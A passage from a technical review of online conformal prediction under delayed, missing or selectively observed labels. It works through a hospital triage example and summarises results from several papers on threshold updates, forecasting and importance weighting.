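The hospital doesn't know the slope but can estimate it from past scores. If 10% of recent true scores lie in a band of width 0.05 around the threshold, the slope is about 2. For that slope, the step has to stay below 0.026 for the threshold to settle, and below 0.006 to avoid overshooting. When delays are irregular, *At Stability's Edge* replaces x(t − d) in the recurrence with an average of past distances, weighted by the probability of each delay.

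Momentum is the usual way to speed up gradient methods, but Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues prove that two classical versions, the heavy-ball method and Nesterov's, lose their accelerated rate under any fixed delay, even with the best constant settings. Their own variant extrapolates further when the delay is longer, and it regains the accelerated rate. The time it needs still grows in proportion to the delay, which a known lower bound shows is unavoidable for such methods. These results assume exact gradients, whereas a hit or a miss is a very noisy signal, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a threshold.

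### Copies are steadier but learn more slowly

A copy with its own threshold always corrects the error of its latest list. The threshold's distance from the right value is multiplied by 1 − a at each turn, so on average the threshold doesn't overshoot if a is at most 1. But each copy uses only one label in 31. The table compares the designs after the clinic closes, using the same simplified model and separate thresholds for the copies.

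| Design and step size | Rounds until half the excess risk is gone | Expected extra misses from the change | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, η = 0.01 | 56 | 15 | Miss rate dips to 6%, then settles |
| One threshold, η = 0.1 | 34 | No settled total | Swings between full lists and a 66% miss rate |
| 31 copies, η = 0.01 | About 1,060 | 465 | Settles without overshoot |
| 31 copies, η = 0.31 | 32 | 15 | Settles on average, but single misses cause large jumps |

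At the same step size, the copies let through 31 times as many extra misses, because each of the 31 thresholds has to rise from 0.80 to 0.95 separately. Multiplying the step by 31 removes this disadvantage and lowers the copies' long-run bound to that of the shared threshold, but it also makes the copies' thresholds noisier. In a calm period, one miss then raises a copy's threshold from 0.80 to 1.08, and that copy's next three patients get the full list.

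The rule that El Halabi and Brandt analyse is less extreme than the one in the table. Each copy has its own working level, but all copies take their cut-offs from one shared window of the most recent 250 or 500 scores. Every label that arrives adds a score to this window, so part of the adaptation happens at the full rate.

Separate levels also have practical side effects. Two patients with identical symptoms who arrive one after the other can get different shortlists. If a label comes back after two rounds instead of 30, a shared threshold uses it immediately, while a copy holds it until its next turn. But the split is natural in some forecasting problems. With hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead, each of the 24 copies handles one hour of the day.

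For the triage stream, a shared threshold with a step near 0.01 looks like the better choice. It corrects the change nearly twenty times faster than copies with the same step, though it overshoots mildly once. The copies are worth considering when the slope is unknown and could be very steep. With either design, a correction helps only if the conditions behind a late label still hold when it arrives.

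### Several lists at once, and help from other hospitals

A hospital may want a 90% list for routine use and a longer 95% list for patients at high risk. If each has its own threshold, random errors can make the 95% list shorter than the 90% list. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, prove that sorting the thresholds afterwards can ruin long-run coverage, because the updates are then based on lists that nobody received. Their method extends the shared update to several levels. It stores a hidden set of thresholds, issues the nearest correctly ordered set, and updates the hidden set with the errors of the issued one. Under delay, it uses the errors from d rounds earlier (D in the paper).

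Their bound is much weaker than Wang and Simeone's, shrinking in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/T. For a single 90% level with η = 0.01, errors of at most 1, a zero starting offset and the triage delay, the bound is 0.54, which barely constrains a miss rate near 10%. Without the delay, it would still be 0.53.

The method did better in practice. Ding and colleagues applied it to forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths from 15 teams for 50 US states, one to four weeks ahead. The calibration error averaged over the states fell for every team and horizon, usually to nearly zero, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. The longest delay was only three rounds in series of 68 to 152 weeks, so the experiment is a weak test of a 30-round delay.

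Other institutions may know their results sooner. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, study a *panel*, a group of units observed over time. In their setting, the other units' outcomes are available before each prediction for the target unit. One of their examples is the Tokyo stock market, which opens after the US session has closed. In a hospital version, the threshold would be a weighted percentile of today's scores at peer hospitals, giving more weight to hospitals whose past patients resembled the target's. The hospital's own late labels would move only the working level. If an outbreak hits the whole region, the peers' scores show it on the first day, before any label from the hospital's own blind period arrives.

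This works only if the peers resemble the target, and no one can confirm that from the data. Tu and Giesecke construct two situations that look identical up to the moment of prediction, even when every past label is known, but the target's miss probability is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

Their update of the working level is the usual one, so its net change again gives an exact count, but only for the labels that have arrived:

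misses − α × (number of labels) = (α − current level)/γ.

Pending and missing labels do not enter the count.

The usual upper limit on the level still holds. By the argument about pending labels, the level stays below 1 + γα(d + 1) when the maximum delay is d. The lower limit fails because it relies on a full list, which can't miss. Tu and Giesecke regard a full list as uninformative and instead use the highest peer score as the threshold, which gives a shorter list that can miss.

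Suppose there are eight peers, all with equal weight and exchangeable with the target. The target's score is the highest of the nine in one round out of nine, so the fallback list misses 11% of the time. The level keeps falling on average, but the list is already at its maximum and can't be corrected further. With 19 such peers, the fallback misses only 5% of the time and the level recovers. Tu and Giesecke's long-run guarantee therefore requires a feasibility condition on the panel. They note that essentially the same algorithm handles longer bounded delays, with similar guarantees.

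On all four real panels tested, from finance, retail and electricity, the method had the highest coverage on the worst-covered units. The similarity weights contributed most when the target's own labels were scarce, and the adaptive level contributed more as labels accumulated. This suggests that peer data could be most valuable during the blind period, but the experiments varied how often labels arrived rather than how late they were.

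### Late labels in false-discovery control

The same delay occurs in online multiple testing, which controls a different error rate. Suppose the triage system raises an alarm for patients who may have an embolism, and the hospital wants the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, to be at most 10%. The system computes a p-value for each patient, which tends to be small only if the patient has an embolism, and raises the alarm when the p-value is below a test level. Each test subtracts its level from an error budget, and each alarm adds to the budget.

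Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, add refunds to this scheme. An alarm for a patient who has an embolism can't be false, so once the diagnosis confirms the embolism, the system takes that test's level off the bill. It keeps the estimate

(levels of confirmed non-embolism cases + levels of all pending cases) / max(1, number of alarms)

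at or below 10%. A pending case counts as if it could still prove a false alarm. Late labels therefore never endanger the guarantee, but they do make the system more cautious than it needs to be.

For example, suppose the system has run 40 tests at a level of 0.005 each and raised two alarms. The tests have used 40 × 0.005 = 0.2, which is the whole budget of 2 × 0.1, so nothing is left if the next test raises no alarm. With a delay of 30, ten diagnoses are known. If four of those patients had an embolism, the refund is 0.02, which the system can use for the next test. With immediate feedback, all 40 diagnoses could have counted toward the refund.

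Lu and colleagues propose a concrete rule that spreads each refund over later rounds, with the largest shares first. Any shares due before the label arrives are lost. If the share k rounds after a test is 1/(k(k + 1)), the first 30 shares make up 30/31 of the refund, so a delay of 30 rounds leaves about 3% of it. Shares that fall more slowly would preserve more of the refund but return it later.

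The hospital could also split the tests into 31 interleaved streams, each with its own budget, so that every stream has its feedback before its next test. Suppose the expected number of false alarms in each stream is at most 10% of its expected number of alarms, where a stream without alarms counts as having one. Adding up the streams gives a limit of 0.1 × (expected alarms + 31). With 500 expected alarms, the limit is 53 false alarms instead of 50. The added 31 matters more when alarms are rare. With 20 expected alarms, the limit rises from two false alarms to five.

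## How much a late label still tells about the present

Over 7,000 rounds, one shared threshold with η = 0.01 keeps the average miss rate within 0.019 of the target, but this puts almost no limit on the miss rate of a particular day. The threshold can move by up to 1.31, which, divided by η, allows up to 131 excess misses in a single stretch, enough for 145 missed diagnoses in a row. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2026) gives a general version of this limit. The limit is useful only for long windows, because a window of 100 rounds cannot contain 131 excess misses.

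How an individual patient fares depends on whether the newest label still describes the patients arriving now. El Halabi and Brandt study this using a bound on the error in a single round and the ratio of the delay to the time over which past errors remain informative.

### A bound for a single round

The bound applies to the interleaved copies, in which each working level waits τ = d + 1 = 31 rounds for its next update. Like the version for immediate feedback, it assumes a hidden environment, such as the children's clinic being open or closed. Each environment has an ideal working level, at which the probability of a miss is exactly α. If p(t) is the actual probability of a miss in round t, then

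average of (p(t) − α)² ≤ K(1 + γ)S/γ + Kγ/2.

S is the average distance between the ideal level now and the ideal level 31 rounds later. K limits how much the miss probability can change with the working level, so changing the level by 0.01 changes the probability by at most 0.01K.

The proof follows the squared distance between the working level and the ideal level.

1. If the level is too high, misses are too frequent, and the update lowers the level on average. This reduces the squared distance by at least (2γ/K) × (p(t) − α)² on average.
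2. A single hit or miss is a noisy signal. The noise adds at most γ² to the squared distance.
3. By the copy's next turn, the ideal level may have moved. This adds at most 2(1 + γ)S on average.
4. In the long run the average squared distance stays constant, so the reduction in the first step can't exceed the two additions. Dividing by 2γ/K gives the bound.

The parts of the bound that depend on γ are KS/γ, for slow adaptation, and Kγ/2, for noise. Their sum is lowest when S/γ² = 1/2, which gives

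γ = √(2S).

At this step size, the bound equals K(√(2S) + S).

With immediate feedback, when the ideal level changed by an average of 0.0000125 per round, the best step was 0.005 and the typical gap was seven percentage points (the square root of the bound, with K = 1). If the ideal level keeps moving in one direction, it moves 31 times as far during the delay, so the best step rises to 0.028 and the typical gap to 17 percentage points. The larger step suits copies that update once every 31 rounds, but a shared threshold might oscillate if the hospital increased its step in the same way.

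The bound is loose, however. Suppose the clinic closes and reopens at random, with each phase lasting 1,000 rounds on average, and the hospital keeps a large calibration sample from when the clinic was open. The ideal working level is 0.1 while the clinic is open and 0.025 while it is closed, and K is 4. With the best step, the bound allows a typical gap of 22 percentage points under immediate feedback and 53 under the delay. A hospital that never adjusted would have no gap while the clinic was open and a gap of 30 points while it was closed, for a typical gap of 21. The bound shows how delay affects the error, but the hospital can't use it to decide whether adapting is worthwhile.

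It also needs much stronger assumptions than the long-run bound:

- The environment follows a hidden Markov chain, and the environment, working levels and losses are jointly *stationary*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same over time. Random closures that recur can satisfy this, but a single permanent closure doesn't.
- The miss probability is *Lipschitz* in the working level, which means that a finite K exists.
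- Each environment has exactly one ideal level, strictly between 0 and 1.
- The miss probability depends only on the environment and the working level. A fixed model and calibration sample satisfy this condition, but with a sliding window of recent scores the contents of the window matter too.

Gibbs and Candès made similar assumptions for immediate feedback. They didn't expect these to hold exactly in practice, but considered their result representative of how the method behaves. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a bound for short stretches that doesn't require a hidden Markov chain, a fixed model or advance knowledge of the size of the shift, but it covers only immediate feedback.

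### Comparing the delay with the memory of the data

The hospital can't observe S, but it can estimate how long errors persist. The simplest model for this is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Each residual (the difference between an outcome and its forecast) equals φ times the previous residual plus fresh noise. The correlation between residuals k rounds apart is φ^k, which can also be written as e^(−k/L), where

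L = −1/log φ.

After L rounds, the correlation has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%. El Halabi and Brandt call L the memory length and define the *delay-to-memory ratio* as r = τ/L. After a delay of τ rounds, the remaining correlation is e^(−r).

L is about 19.5 rounds for φ = 0.95 and about 99.5 for φ = 0.99. With the triage delay of τ = 31, the ratio τ/L is 1.59 for φ = 0.95 and 0.31 for φ = 0.99. Suppose an outbreak pushes the true diagnoses' scores 0.1 above their usual average, and this excess fades like an AR(1) residual. By the time the label can first affect a shortlist, the expected excess is 0.02 for φ = 0.95 and 0.07 for φ = 0.99.

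Using the old residual helps less than these correlations suggest. For normally distributed residuals, a forecaster who knew φ and the newest residual exactly could shorten the prediction interval by 32% at φ = 0.99, but only by 2% at φ = 0.95. Past a ratio of about 1, using the old residual shortens the interval very little.

The size of the errors can also persist when their direction does not. In a GARCH process, a standard model of financial volatility, large errors tend to follow large errors, but their signs are unpredictable, so the memory length comes from the correlation between squared residuals. In a regime-switching process, it comes from the hidden regime. If each of two regimes continues with probability 0.99 per round, a regime lasts 100 rounds on average and its memory length is 49.5. When the regimes differ only in the spread of the errors, the residuals are uncorrelated,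 and a hospital that checked only the correlation between residuals would wrongly conclude that the data have no memory.

### Where the ratio predicts performance

El Halabi and Brandt tested the ratio on six families of simulated residuals: independent normal draws, AR(1), GARCH, regime switching, and sudden shifts in the mean or the spread. Most runs had 7,000 rounds and delays τ of up to 40, and the results are averages over 10 random seeds.

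Their main measure was the *interval score*, the width of the interval plus a penalty for each miss, so lower scores are better. At α = 0.1, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the interval. For each setting they picked a step size with a near-minimal score, preferring one with at least 89% coverage. The results therefore come from a method tuned with hindsight, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

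For the three persistent families, they plotted the scores first against the delay and then against the ratio. If the ratio determines the scores, processes with different memory lengths should fall on one curve in the second plot. They grouped the points into 12 bins and measured how much the scores varied within each bin.

| Residuals | What persists | Reduction in scatter from using the ratio |
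|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | The residual itself | 79% |
| GARCH | The size of the residual | 46% |
| Regimes with different means | The regime | 9% |
| Regimes with different spreads | The regime | 27% |
| Regimes that differ in both | The regime | 10% |

The control used independent residuals, so old labels contained no information about the next residual and the delay made no difference. The score worsened from about 4.15 at γ = 0.001 to 4.43 at γ = 0.128 at every delay.

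For AR(1) residuals, the method usually beat this control when the ratio was below 1. At φ = 0.99 and a delay of one round, the score was about 2.3, though part of the gain came from intervals that were too short, with coverage of 83% to 86%. Above a ratio of about 1, the scores were close to the control's or worse. Large steps worked best at low ratios, but near a ratio of 1 the selected step size fell sharply, often to the smallest tested.

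The single-round bound leads to the opposite conclusion, because √(2S) doesn't shrink as the delay grows. It assumes the working level has to follow the environment. But once the newest label no longer predicts the present, a steady level that suits the average environment gives better intervals. For the triage stream, a small step would therefore be better if φ is near 0.95 and a larger one if it is near 0.99, subject to the stability limit for a shared threshold.

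The GARCH results had no such turning point, and a low ratio didn't guarantee that adaptation helped. In the most persistent process, which had a memory length of 99.5 rounds, the score rose above the control between delays of 5 and 10, when the ratio was at most 0.1.

The ratio explained little of the overall score when the data switched between regimes. When regimes were long, the recent scores came mostly from one regime, so the interval fitted that regime closely and performed badly if the other one took over during the delay. When switching was frequent, the recent scores mixed both regimes, so a switch made little difference.

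The ratio was better at predicting whether *normalisation* helps. Normalisation divides past residuals by their current spread and then rescales the new interval. El Halabi and Brandt gave the method the true spread at the time of each forecast, which a real system would have to estimate. Plotting the benefit against the ratio reduced the scatter by 50% for GARCH, 83% for regimes with different spreads and 84% for regimes that differed in both respects. In the GARCH runs, normalisation generally helped when the ratio was below 1 and became harmful near 1, because the spread had changed by the time the outcome arrived. When the method instead rescaled with the true spread at the target time, the benefit persisted, and at a ratio of about 3 the score was 20% better than without normalisation. A good forecast of future spread could recover part of that gain.

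The ratio was least useful for short-term reliability, which El Halabi and Brandt measured as the largest coverage error in any window of 100 or 250 rounds. For AR(1) residuals, this error generally grew with the ratio, but at the same ratio it was larger for more persistent processes. A hospital with a low ratio can therefore expect late labels to be informative, but can't infer that its miss rate will be steady.

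### Recovery after a sudden shift

A sudden shift has no memory length, so El Halabi and Brandt measured recovery time instead. Each run had 800 normal rounds, 800 shifted rounds and 800 normal rounds. They calculated coverage over the latest 100 rounds and counted how many rounds it stayed below 89% the first time it dropped below that level. The table gives the recovery times for a calibration window of 250 scores.

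| Shift | τ = 1 | τ = 5 | τ = 30 | τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 1 standard deviation | 99 | 151 | 184 | 178 |
| Mean moves by 4 standard deviations | 102 | 131 | 112 | 114 |
| Spread doubles | 136 | 162 | 209 | 223 |
| Spread grows eightfold | 132 | 165 | 152 | 143 |

A longer delay slowed recovery from the moderate shifts, but recovery from the two large shifts was faster at τ = 40 than at τ = 5. El Halabi and Brandt attribute the faster recovery partly to the larger steps selected at the longest delays, which correct more strongly once labels arrive.

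The 100-round average also hides some of the damage. A burst of misses stays in the average for 100 rounds, so most substantial dips last about that long even if the intervals recover sooner. The depth of the dip is more informative, and it generally increased with the delay. When the mean moves by four standard deviations, almost every outcome falls outside the old interval, so the system makes about 40 misses before the first correction at τ = 40, compared with five at τ = 5. A shorter calibration window sped up recovery from most shifts in the mean but slowed it for most shifts in the spread.

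### Predicting the error in multi-step forecasts

All the rules so far react only after a loss arrives. Wang and Hyndman try to predict part of the next error from a pattern that appears when a system forecasts several steps ahead.

Suppose a hospital forecasts its patient numbers three days ahead, every day. Monday's forecast for Thursday can't anticipate surprises on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Tuesday's forecast for Friday can't anticipate those on Wednesday, Thursday or Friday. The two forecast errors share two days of surprises, so they are correlated. Thursday's forecast for Sunday shares none with Monday's. For a forecast h steps ahead, the error is

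ε(t+h) + θ₁ε(t+h−1) + … + θ₍h−1₎ε(t+1) + remainder,

where each ε is one day's surprise and the θ weights describe how it carries forward. Without the remainder and with constant weights, this is a *moving average* of order h − 1. Wang and Hyndman prove the formula for the best possible forecasts of a general autoregressive process, treating future values of the predictors as known. The remainder is zero if the process is linear in its past values. Otherwise, its size depends on how curved the relationship is and how large the shorter-horizon errors are.

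Their method, *autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction* (AcMCP), keeps separate thresholds for the upper and lower ends of the interval at each horizon. Each threshold is the sum of three parts:

1. a threshold that moves after each late hit or miss, like the shared threshold for the triage stream;
2. a correction based on the running total of excess misses, which becomes strong enough to force a hit or a miss if the total strays too far;
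3. a forecast of the coming error.

The third part averages the predictions of two models. One is a moving average of order h − 1, fitted to past h-step errors. The other is a regression that predicts the h-step error from the shorter-horizon errors of the same forecast. Those errors aren't known yet either, so the method uses predictions of them.

The second part provides the long-run guarantee, which holds even if the error forecasts are poor. After n evaluated forecasts, the miss rate at each end is within (c·g(n) + h)/n of its target. Here c·g(n) is the running total at which the correction takes over, and it must grow more slowly than n. For h = 31 and n = 7,000, the delay adds 0.0044 to this bound at each end, the same as for one shared threshold.

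The moving-average pattern helps with prediction less than it seems to. When the hospital issues a new forecast, the newest h-step error it knows is h rounds older than the one it wants to predict. A moving average of order h − 1 has no correlation at that distance, so its best prediction is the average error. If the forecasts are already optimal, there is nothing left to predict, but the third part can still correct a forecaster that has been consistently too high or too low. One of Wang and Hyndman's simulations fits this reading, since the forecasting model matched the process that generated the data and the intervals with and without the third part mostly overlapped.

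On real data, AcMCP produced shorter intervals than a version with a generic error forecaster. Wang and Hyndman predicted daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, one to seven days ahead, with a 90% target. AcMCP's average interval width was 18.94% smaller three days ahead and 22.29% smaller seven days ahead. Some of this gain may come from removing a poor error forecaster, since they note that an error forecaster can make intervals more variable when the errors have no predictable structure. But AcMCP's intervals were also narrower than those of a version with no error forecaster, particularly at longer horizons.

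AcMCP's advantage was smaller against a simpler rule that adjusts one working level for each horizon and each end of the interval. Wang and Hyndman chose this rule's step size with hindsight, using the test data. For electricity demand, AcMCP still had the smaller average width at six of the seven horizons, but the simpler rule had the smaller median width at most of them. For monthly spending on eating out, AcMCP's intervals were considerably wider at horizons of six months or more. At 11 months, they were 43% wider on average and covered 88.7% of outcomes, compared with 85.7% for the simpler rule.

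In *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) found a similarly mixed result for forecasts of New South Wales electricity prices 15 to 60 minutes ahead. A version with a naive error forecaster had the narrowest intervals at 15 minutes, while AcMCP had the narrowest at 45 and 60 minutes. Over all horizons, AcMCP's average width was 47.2 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, compared with 53.0 for ordinary split conformal prediction on a moving window. But split conformal prediction had a slightly better interval score (89.1 against 90.2) and higher coverage (90.5% against 88.9%).

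Two other methods use multi-step forecasts to choose better interval widths. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024) sets the current working level by planning over predicted future intervals, weighing interval length against misses. *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (Li, Menacho and Rodríguez, 2025) chooses the intervals for all horizons jointly, within limits that preserve the underlying update's long-run guarantee.

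The AcMCP experiments used horizons of at most 12 rounds, so they are weak evidence about a delay of 31 rounds. The triage shortlist also has no signed error, because a missed diagnosis is neither too high nor too low. To use the same idea, the hospital would have to forecast the scores of the true diagnoses, which would help only if those scores remain predictable across 31 rounds.

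## Labels that never arrive, arrive selectively or cannot all be tracked

A fixed delay postpones each correction to the threshold, but every loss is eventually used. If the hospital follows up only some of its patients, it never learns the losses for the others. The threshold then settles where 10% of the followed-up patients have a miss, and those patients may differ from the rest. The usual remedy is to give more weight to labels that the hospital was unlikely to see, which works only if it knows how likely it was to see each one.

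### Weighting by the chance of seeing a label

Suppose half the patients arrive by day and half by night. At the current threshold, the lists miss 6% of diagnoses by day and 14% by night, so the overall miss rate is 10%. The hospital follows up a random half of the day patients and a random tenth of the night patients. Out of 1,000 patients, it learns 250 day diagnoses with 15 misses and 50 night diagnoses with 7 misses. The observed miss rate is 22/300, or 7.3%, so the update lowers the threshold even though it was already right.

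*Inverse probability weighting* divides each observed contribution by the probability of observing it. A day label then counts twice and a night label ten times, and the 22 observed misses count as 15 × 2 + 7 × 10 = 100, which is the true number. Let p(t) be the probability that the hospital learns the label of round t. If the label arrives, the update is

r(t+1) = r(t) + η(L(t) − α)/p(t),

and if it doesn't, the threshold stays where it is. The average move is p(t) × η(L(t) − α)/p(t) = η(L(t) − α), the same as with full labelling. For this to hold, p(t) must be above zero, and once p(t) is fixed, the draw that decides on follow-up must not depend on whether the list missed.

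Small labelling probabilities make the update noisy. For a given loss, the variance of the weighted contribution is (1/p(t) − 1)(L(t) − α)². This is zero when p(t) = 1 and nine times the squared unweighted contribution when p(t) = 0.1. With η = 0.01 and one label in ten observed, an observed miss raises the threshold by 0.09 instead of 0.009. In the calm periods of the triage example, the miss probability then usually lies between 5.3% and 14.7%, compared with 8.5% to 11.5% under full labelling. On average, the threshold follows a change no faster than it does under full labelling.

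*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) applies this update to a robot that learns a task by copying a human expert. The expert steps in only occasionally, so each label arrives immediately or never. The robot keeps an interval around its predicted action and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. In one experiment, the expert switched from wiping a whiteboard in straight lines to wiping in a zig-zag. The robot then requested up to 35 timesteps of feedback, far more than when the expert kept to straight lines. These requests make labels more likely just when the data have changed. If the permitted width is too large, the robot hardly ever asks, and p(t) falls to the chance that the expert intervenes unprompted.

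When every round has the same probability of being observed, weighting only rescales the step size. In tests on Amazon's share price, one price in ten was observed. With weights and a step of 0.1, the intervals around an autoregressive forecast covered 90.3% of prices and had an average width of 47. An unweighted step of 1.0 gave exactly the same result, because dividing by a constant 0.1 makes the step ten times larger. With weights and a step of 1.0, the average width was 425. Weighting therefore corrects a bias only when the probabilities differ between rounds, as they do for day and night patients.

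For a fixed step and a smallest probability p, the average miss rate is within

B/(ηT) + 1/(pT)

of the target. With η = 0.01 and p = 0.1, this is 0.0157, only slightly more than under full labelling. But the bound applies to the expected miss rate, as Wang and Simeone make explicit when they extend it to general losses. Under full labelling, the threshold's net change divided by η gave the exact number of excess misses. Partial labelling adds a random error, which is zero on average. If the miss probability stays near 10%, the standard deviation of this error is √(7,000 × 0.09 × 9), or about 75 misses. A single hospital could easily end the stream with 800 misses instead of 700.

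### Following up only a few patients at a time

A case must stay open until its label arrives, so with a delay of 30 rounds, following every patient in the triage stream means keeping 31 cases open at once. If the hospital has room for only K open cases, it has to decide which patients to follow and for how long. Following the K most recent patients fails when K = 4, because the hospital closes every case long before the diagnosis arrives and never learns any labels.

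Wang and Simeone's method, *capacity-aware online conformal risk control*, makes this decision at random so that the probabilities are known. The open cases form the *tracking set*, and each round goes as follows.

1. The system issues the shortlist and closes every open case whose time limit has run out.
2. If the shortlist is full or empty, the loss is certain to be 0 or 1. The system updates the threshold at once and doesn't follow the patient.
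3. For any other shortlist, it draws a random time limit, the *proxy delay*, from a distribution that the designer chooses. One possible outcome is not to follow the patient at all.
4. If the draw favours follow-up and a place is free, the patient enters the tracking set. If no place is free, the label is lost.
5. At the end of the round, the labels that have come due for open cases arrive. The system updates the threshold with their weighted losses and closes those cases.

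The weight on an observed loss has up to two factors. Suppose a label took 20 rounds to arrive and a quarter of the proxy delays are 20 rounds or longer. The patient then had a 25% chance of staying in the tracking set long enough, so the loss gets a weight of 4. If the system also has a maximum waiting time, and 90% of labels arrive within it, the weight of every observed loss is multiplied by 1/0.9, which brings this one to about 4.4.

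If nothing is known about the delays except their maximum, d_max, the best distribution for the resulting bound is a weighted coin toss. With probability p the system follows the patient for up to d_max rounds, and otherwise it doesn't follow the patient at all. Wang and Simeone's Theorem 1 then limits the gap between the expected average loss and α to

B/(ηT) + (K + 1)/(pT) + (x·e^(1−x))^K, where x = p·d_max/K.

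The first two terms come from the telescoping sum. At most K + 1 pending losses can push the threshold past its limit, and each push can be up to 1/p times its usual size. The third term bounds the probability that all places are taken when a patient arrives. The weights can't correct for labels lost this way. They assume that every patient had a chance p of follow-up, but a patient who arrives when all places are taken has no chance of it. A higher p brings in more labels but also fills the places more often. The quantity x is the expected share of places in use if every case stays open for d_max rounds.

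With a suitable p, the last two terms together are at most

(2e + 1) × (d_max/T)^(K/(K+1)).

For the triage stream, this is about 0.42 for K = 1 and 0.08 for K = 4. Minimising the terms of Theorem 1 directly gives roughly 0.30 and 0.05. Even 0.05 is half the target miss rate, and the first term adds 0.014 at η = 0.01. If all 31 open cases can be tracked, the delay contributes only 0.0044.

The exponent K/(K+1) approaches 1 as K grows, and Wang and Simeone show that a capacity on the order of ln(T/d_max), which is 5.5 here, is enough to match the rate of unlimited tracking. The bounds can still differ when the rates match, and K = 6 still gives a bound of 0.06.

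The best p is very small, so the weights are large. For K = 4, the hospital would follow about one patient in 55. For K = 1, it would follow about one in 500, or 14 patients in the whole stream. With K = 4 and η = 0.01, a single observed miss raises the threshold from 0.80 to about 1.29, and roughly the next 290 patients get the full list of diagnoses. A step of 0.001 would avoid this but increase the first term of the bound to 0.14.

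If the delays are independent draws from a known distribution, the system can keep a case open only while its label is likely enough to arrive soon to justify the time the case would occupy a place, and otherwise give the place to another case. The rate then depends on the mean delay instead of the maximum, which helps most when a few labels take far longer than the rest.

Wang and Simeone tested the method on four tasks, averaging each result over 1,000 runs. They used the design for independent delays in the first two tasks and the coin toss in the other two, where slow labels came in clusters.

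| Task | Target risk | Mean delay (maximum) | Does first-in, first-out reach the target? | Set sizes of the capacity-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining tumours in images | 0.1 | 32 (150) | Only from K = 8 | Match unlimited tracking at K = 32 |
| Answering open questions | 0.3 | 30 (100) | Only from K = 16 | Close to unlimited tracking at K = 32 |
| Classifying images in a hierarchy | 0.02 | 16 (100) | Not at K = 1, 2 or 4 | Larger than with unlimited tracking at every K tested |
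| Choosing radio beams | 0.2 | 20 (100) | At no K tested | About 7 of 11 beams at K = 1, near unlimited tracking from K = 8 |

The capacity-aware method approached the target in all four tasks as K grew, but at K = 1 it did so slowly and varied widely between runs. First-in, first-out sometimes produced smaller sets, but only while its risk was above the target. A third policy, which drew the proxy delays from the distribution of the true delays, had the same problem. It needed about 23 places in the tumour task, so with K = 16 or fewer it kept running out of room and losing labels.

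The design for independent delays fails when delays are correlated. In the image-classification task with K = 4, Wang and Simeone increased the time over which delays stay similar from 1 round to 10,000. The risk stayed near 0.02 up to about 10 rounds, then approached twice the target. This is probably because the places fill up during a slow stretch and few labels arrive before their time limits, while the weights still assume the average chance of arriving in time. The coin toss kept the risk near the target throughout, because its probability of following a patient doesn't depend on the delays. Hospital delays probably cluster, since a laboratory backlog slows many results at once, so the coin toss is the safer choice despite its longer lists.

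### When misses take longer to confirm than hits

The second level of the weight assumes that slow labels resemble fast ones, which is often untrue in a hospital. A test may confirm a listed condition within a day, while a diagnosis that nobody suspected may take weeks.

Suppose the lists miss 100 diagnoses in 1,000 rounds, and the hospital closes each case after 30 rounds. By then it has confirmed half of the misses and 90% of the hits, or 50 misses and 810 hits. The observed miss rate is 50/860, or 5.8%, instead of 10%. The hospital knows that it has 86% of the labels, but weighting them all by 1/0.86 gives 58 misses and 942 hits, which is still a 5.8% miss rate. Separate weights of 1/0.5 for misses and 1/0.9 for hits recover the 100 misses and 900 hits.

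An adaptive threshold makes the error worse because it lowers the threshold until the observed miss rate reaches 10%. At that point the true miss rate is 16.7%, since half of 16.7% is one-tenth of all confirmed labels. Over 7,000 rounds, there would be about 1,170 misses instead of 700, and the hospital's statistics would show nothing unusual.

Waiting longer removes the bias if every label arrives eventually. The coin-toss design does this by keeping each chosen case open up to the maximum delay, so late misses count as much as early hits. If the hospital can't wait, it can use an update that only requires knowing c, the share of misses it confirms in time. The system lowers the threshold by ηα in every round, which requires no label, and raises it by η/c for each confirmed miss. The average move is again η times the difference between the true miss rate and α, so the hospital doesn't need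 to know what share of hits it confirms in time.

The same problem arose earlier in online advertising, where the label is whether someone who clicks on an advertisement later buys. An advertiser who trains a model today has to record recent clicks without a purchase as failures, even though some will still lead to a purchase. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) calls this mismatch between recorded and true labels a *feedback shift*. A hospital that counts every patient as a hit until someone reports a missed diagnosis has the same mismatch. In the example, it would record 50 misses in 1,000 rounds, and its threshold would settle where the true miss rate is 20%.

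Yasui and Fujita correct the records with importance weights and prove that the correction is consistent, which means that it gives the right answer with enough data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) gives the weight for a case with input x and recorded label y as

P(true label = y | x) / P(recorded label = y | x).

If all patients have the same inputs, a recorded miss gets a weight of 0.10/0.05 = 2 and a recorded hit gets 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. The 50 recorded misses then count as 100 and the 950 recorded hits as 900.

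The numerator is the true miss rate, which the hospital doesn't know, so the weights have to come from a model of the delays. According to *Follow the Prophet* (2021), Olivier Chapelle's model, the first of this kind, assumed that the delay between click and purchase follows an exponential distribution, and a later extension dropped that assumption. Models that learn continuously often use a different method, which records every click as a failure at once and adds a second copy, marked as a success, if a purchase follows. The copies distort the data. With 1,000 patients and 100 misses, the hospital would have 1,100 records and a miss rate of 9.1% instead of 10%, even after every label had arrived. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) describes a later method that also duplicates the true failures and adjusts the weights to match.

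The simplest way to estimate c is to take patients from several months ago whose diagnoses are now complete and count how many of their misses the hospital confirmed within 30 rounds. This assumes that delays haven't changed since then. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* notes that earlier methods often make the same assumption. If the laboratory slows down and confirms 40% of misses in time instead of 50%, but the hospital keeps its weight of 2, the true miss rate settles at 12.5%.

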